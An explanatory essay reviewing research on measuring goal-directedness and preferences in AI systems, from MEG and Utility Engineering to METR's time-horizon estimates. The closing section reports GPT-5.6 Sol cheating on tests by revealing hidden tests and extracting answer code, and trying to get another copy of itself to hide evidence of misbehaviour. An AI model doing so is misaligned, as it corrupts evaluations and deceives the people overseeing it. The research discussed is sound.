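When we don't know a system's utility function, we can calculate MEG for many candidates and take the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a simulated world, where an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal while the wind sometimes blows it towards a cliff. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score fell, as it should. They then enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and gave the agent the best policy each time. The agent's score for its actual reward function fell, because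 more policies do well when the goal is large, so doing well is weaker evidence of aiming at it. But the score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high. The agent always made for the nearest goal squares, so the search found a utility function that rewarded only those, which was narrower than the agent's actual goal.

MEG can also fail to distinguish means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a system's decisions affect a final outcome only through an intermediate one, its MEG score is at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the final one. Suppose a trading program's goal is to have more money next week, and its decisions can affect next week's balance only through tomorrow's. Its score will be at least as high for tomorrow's balance, even if that balance is only a means to its goal.

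A deterministic system gets the highest possible score if we let utility depend on its own actions, just as Shah's twitching robot maximises a utility function that rewards each twitch. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting researchers choose which features of the world the utility function can depend on, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. If the mouse is pursuing something the researchers didn't include, its score may be misleadingly low.

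The choice can also exclude some aims. Abel and Ho describe a theorem that reward functions of a standard kind, which depend only on the agent's latest experience, cannot express every aim. Suppose we want a robot to turn the same way in each of two rooms, whether left or right. If we reward each turn separately, left-left can beat left-right only if turning left in the second room earns more than turning right. Right-right can beat right-left only if turning left there earns less, so no set of rewards can make both matching pairs beat the mismatched ones.

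### Whether the score describes the agent or our model of it

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think a score such as MEG measures only how well a formal model fits a system.

Some of their examples involve goals the agent cannot affect. If there is no cheese in the grid, or if a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes, then wandering at random looks the same as pursuing the goal. MEG is 0 here, which seems right, since the mouse's moves give no evidence about what it wants. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that whether the mouse can affect its goal may depend on how we describe the situation. We could treat arriving at the black hole from the left and from the right as different outcomes, much as Maurice distinguished two ways of staying at home.

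Their more damaging objection is that MEG doesn't distinguish having a goal from being able to reach it. A mouse that is desperate for cheese but can't smell it will go the right way half the time and score 0, and so will a mouse that can smell the cheese but doesn't care about it.

Another of their objections concerns how precisely we describe a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. If the grid only contains one kind of food, all these goals predict the same moves. An experimenter could replace the cheese with bread, but there will always be other goals she hasn't tested. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a false goal can predict behaviour well in a setting where it happens to coincide with the true one, and suggest that changing the setting may help to separate them.

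The problem gets harder when there is more than one agent. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice competing for the cheese. If the second mouse walks away from it, it may be bluffing or may just have a poor sense of smell. To tell which, the first mouse has to consider what the second believes about it, including what the second thinks the first believes. MEG assumes a single agent, and methods that allow for several quickly become impractical to compute as the number of possible decisions grows.

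Researchers have also looked for goals inside the system, which might avoid these difficulties. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to identify a network's task from its weights. The program did no better than guessing. They concluded that networks can implement the same goal in so many ways that the goal leaves no recognisable trace. But they used toy networks and looked only at the weights, whereas other researchers examine activations, the signals inside a network as it processes an input. Rajcic and Søgaard also accept that a different kind of program might have done better. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests how an agent behaves when its environment changes and also probes its internal representations.

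Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a score depends on the researcher's model, but this doesn't make it arbitrary. Once we have chosen the grid, the cheese and the utility function, anyone who watches the mouse long enough will get 0.19. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures may still be useful if researchers make their assumptions clear, though they would rather observe how AI systems behave in realistic simulations.

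### How much of its ability a model uses

Tom Everitt, who helped to develop MEG, later proposed a measure meant to separate goals from ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. They calculate it as

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of ability − random performance)

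A score of 0 means the model did no better than chance, and 1 means it used its abilities fully. Suppose a model has to build a tall tower from two of five blocks. Choosing at random gives an average height of 15 cm, and the model could average 17 cm if it used all its ability. If it averages 16.5 cm, it scores 1.5/2 = 0.75. A weaker model that averages 16.5 cm scores 1 if that is the best it can do.

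Everitt and colleagues tested models on tasks like this in a simulated world of blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. A model can measure a block any number of times, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For a 10 cm block, averaging four readings reduces the typical error from about 1 cm to about 0.5 cm.

To find out what a model could achieve, they gave it the parts of the task separately. For the tower, they asked it to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. A simulation then took the true heights of a set of blocks, added one of these errors to each, and picked the two blocks that now seemed tallest. After 10,000 repetitions, the average true height of the chosen pairs showed how well the model would do if it measured blocks as carefully during the larger task as it did when measuring was all it had to do. They used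 similar simulations for the other tasks:

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, making the lower one as high as possible | Listing arrangements, working out their heights, choosing the best |
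| Plan and execute | Do the same, and also build the towers | The same three, and building a given arrangement |
| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights in advance | All five |

In the third and fourth tasks, each action had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and the model had a 20% chance of receiving an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 1.5 Flash. They ran each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks. Most models did not use their abilities fully. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but they seemed to score slightly below 1, which would mean full use, on the information-gathering and combined tasks.

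Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, noted that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. It built worse towers than it could have.

The scores depended on how close each model came to the performance its separate abilities allowed, rather than on performance alone. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high on it because they did about as well as those abilities allowed. The GPT-4 models scored lower because they were nearly perfect at building a given arrangement on its own, but no better than the others at planning and building together. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the measure reflects something stable about them. When the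 researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", it did better, but still not as well as it could have.

The estimate of ability assumes that a model tries harder on a short task than on a long one. If a model is also careless when it measures a single block, the simulation underestimates its ability, and the model's goal-directedness score comes out too high. A low score might also mean that the model didn't see how to combine the parts. Everitt and colleagues checked the records and found that the models nearly always had the right idea, though some needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. They also had the Gemini models do the parts of two tasks one after another in a single conversation, and found that its length usually didn't explain the poor results.

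But the score only concerns the goal in the model's instructions. Developers may also train models to keep answers short and finish promptly. A model with the goals of finishing promptly and building a tall tower may have good reason to stop after one measurement. Everitt and colleagues compare this to an animal saving its energy. We would need to know what other goals the model has, and how much weight it gives them, to tell whether it is irrational or just not fully committed to the tower.

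### Scoring coherence without judging values

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models what they preferred instead of giving them a goal. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, and an asteroid devastating the earth. They showed each model pairs of these outcomes, chosen to be as informative as possible, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question several times, with the outcomes in both orders, to measure how often the model preferred one to the other.

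To turn these answers into utilities, they gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that a model prefers *x* to *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( [μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] / √[σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)] )

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. If a kayak has an average utility of 1 and a horse 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the kayak about 84% of the time.

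Mazeika and colleagues scored coherence by checking how well the utilities predicted the model's choices, how often its preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle, and whether the utility of a gamble was close to the probability-weighted average of its possible results. None of these scores depends on what the model prefers, so they measure coherence but not substantive rationality. If we reversed every answer, so that a model that had preferred less poverty now preferred more, all three scores would stay the same.

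Larger models were more coherent. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples formed a cycle, and the utilities of gambles came closer to the expected utilities of their outcomes. These models also valued some outcomes as means to others, for example by preferring a situation with a 70% chance of a good result to one with a 20% chance. Mazeika and colleagues then asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

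The models' preferences also changed with scale. Larger models had more similar preferences and were more opposed to gaining power by force and to having their own preferences changed. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that preferences became more alike because developers train the models on much the same text. If so, we can learn little from this about whether intelligence itself favours certain ends, and the finding is compatible with the orthogonality thesis. But we can't assume that competence and values vary independently among actual models just because we can score them separately.

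Some of the preferences were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would exchange about ten American lives for one Japanese life, based on how it ranked different numbers of deaths prevented or lives saved. A model that valued American and Japanese lives equally could have been just as coherent.

The method may make models look more coherent than they are. Suppose a model always answers "A". Because the researchers average over both orders, it will seem indifferent between every two outcomes, though it is only responding to the order. Behavioural economists similarly treat the effect of an irrelevant detail as a mistake. Mazeika and colleagues also treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but an agent that is indifferent between two outcomes can still have complete preferences. An even split between "A" and "B" could mean either that the model is indifferent or that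 it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. To tell these apart, the researchers could make one outcome slightly better and see whether the model then favours it.

### Whether these preferences affect what models do

Several later papers question how far such preferences extend beyond the test. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) reports that rephrasing moral questions reveals inconsistencies that a single phrasing would hide. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that a model's preferences among countries change with its deployment context, and asks whether its utilities are any more stable. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a dilemma for test designers. We can't tell which of two values matters more to a model unless it has to choose between them, but answers to forced choices are very sensitive to framing and generalise poorly.

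In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models would work harder for what they say they prefer. They first repeated the main part of the earlier experiment with seven newer models, using outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing, so this part of the earlier result held up well.

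They then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and to translate from Chinese. They told each model that it was in a competition and that, if it won, a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome, which was sometimes one the model had ranked highly and sometimes one it had ranked low. Three other language models compared the results without knowing which outcome the writer had been offered.

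If the preferences motivated the models, the models should have done better work for the outcomes they ranked highly. Excluding ties, the judges preferred that work 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better. When Zhou and Ackerman urged them to make an effort, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time. The description of the prize could also affect a model's work. When winning would fund something harmful, the judges preferred the model's work to what it produced with no prize only 40.5% of the time.

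The main result has several possible explanations. The models may not want the outcomes in any sense beyond answering questions about them. They may want the outcomes but fail to do what would bring them about. Or they may not believe that the sponsor exists. The models did worse work for harmful causes, which is some evidence against the last explanation, but they could have learned to avoid helping with anything harmful, even in fiction. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that we should not treat coherent answers as evidence that a preference will affect behaviour elsewhere. They also cite an experiment by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did match the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks.

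A more direct approach is to give models real choices. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) does this with pairs of tasks, and criticizes an earlier comparison of what models say and do for using only hypothetical choices. It reports that Yamin and colleagues, who also studied actual choices, found only moderate coherence. The high coherence found in *Utility Engineering* may therefore result partly from its use of a questionnaire.

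### Changing a model's values by training

If values and competence are separate in a trained model, it should be possible to change one without changing the other. Mazeika and colleagues tried to do this with a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They simulated a representative assembly of American citizens based on census data, and trained the model to give the answers the assembly would give. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. How often it chose the option to which it assigned the highest utility, when answering open questions, fell only from 36.6% to 30.0%.

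This shows that training can change many of a model's stated preferences while mostly preserving the connection between those preferences and its other answers. But the connection was already weak before training, and it does not measure general ability. We would also want to know whether the new preferences affect the model's work, because Zhou and Ackerman found no such effect in larger models.

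In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. As an unintended result, the models sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Training on the same kind of code did not have this effect when the user in the examples asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a class on security. So the models seem to have learned something about the intention behind the code as well as how to write it.

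Results like these are evidence against the idea that developers can adjust a model's goals one at a time. They are consistent with the orthogonality thesis and in one way support it. If a model keeps most of its abilities when its answers turn malicious, then similar abilities can serve very different goals. But the goals a model acquires may depend on how its training examples fit together, so some goals that are possible in principle may be harder to produce than others.

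### When competence depends on the goal we attribute

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures competence by a model's *time horizon*, which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June, METR (2026) published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

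To calculate a time horizon, METR had to decide how to count these runs. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves four honestly, fails two honestly, and gets the right result on the other four by cheating. Its success rate is 40% if cheating is failure, 80% if it is success, and 67% if we discard those runs. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice made an enormous difference:

| How to count cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
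|---|---|---|
| As failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This would put GPT-5.6 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, an article in the AI publication Transformer. If cheating counts as success, the estimate is nearly seven working weeks. METR considers neither of these estimates, nor a third, a robust measurement.

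The first figure is appropriate if the model's goal was to solve each task within the rules, and the last if its goal was to pass the test by any means. A run in which it extracts the answer fails at the first goal but succeeds efficiently at the second. We can also set aside the model's own goal and measure only how well it does what METR wants, but the result then depends on its willingness to follow the rules as well as its skill. A model that could have solved a task honestly but took a shortcut gets the same score as one that could only have cheated.

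Discarding the runs in which the model cheated assumes that the remaining runs are typical. They were not, because the model had cheated in every usable run of several long tasks, and long tasks are the most informative for measuring a high time horizon. METR also thinks the wording of its instructions may affect how often models cheat. Some of the cheating might therefore come from misunderstanding what METR wanted.

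METR still thought that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models, and that it could not fully automate AI research. METR based this on other test results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, not on any of the three time horizons.

The same difficulty makes good behaviour hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR might become more worried if later models cheated much less, because those models could have learned either to follow the rules or to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.
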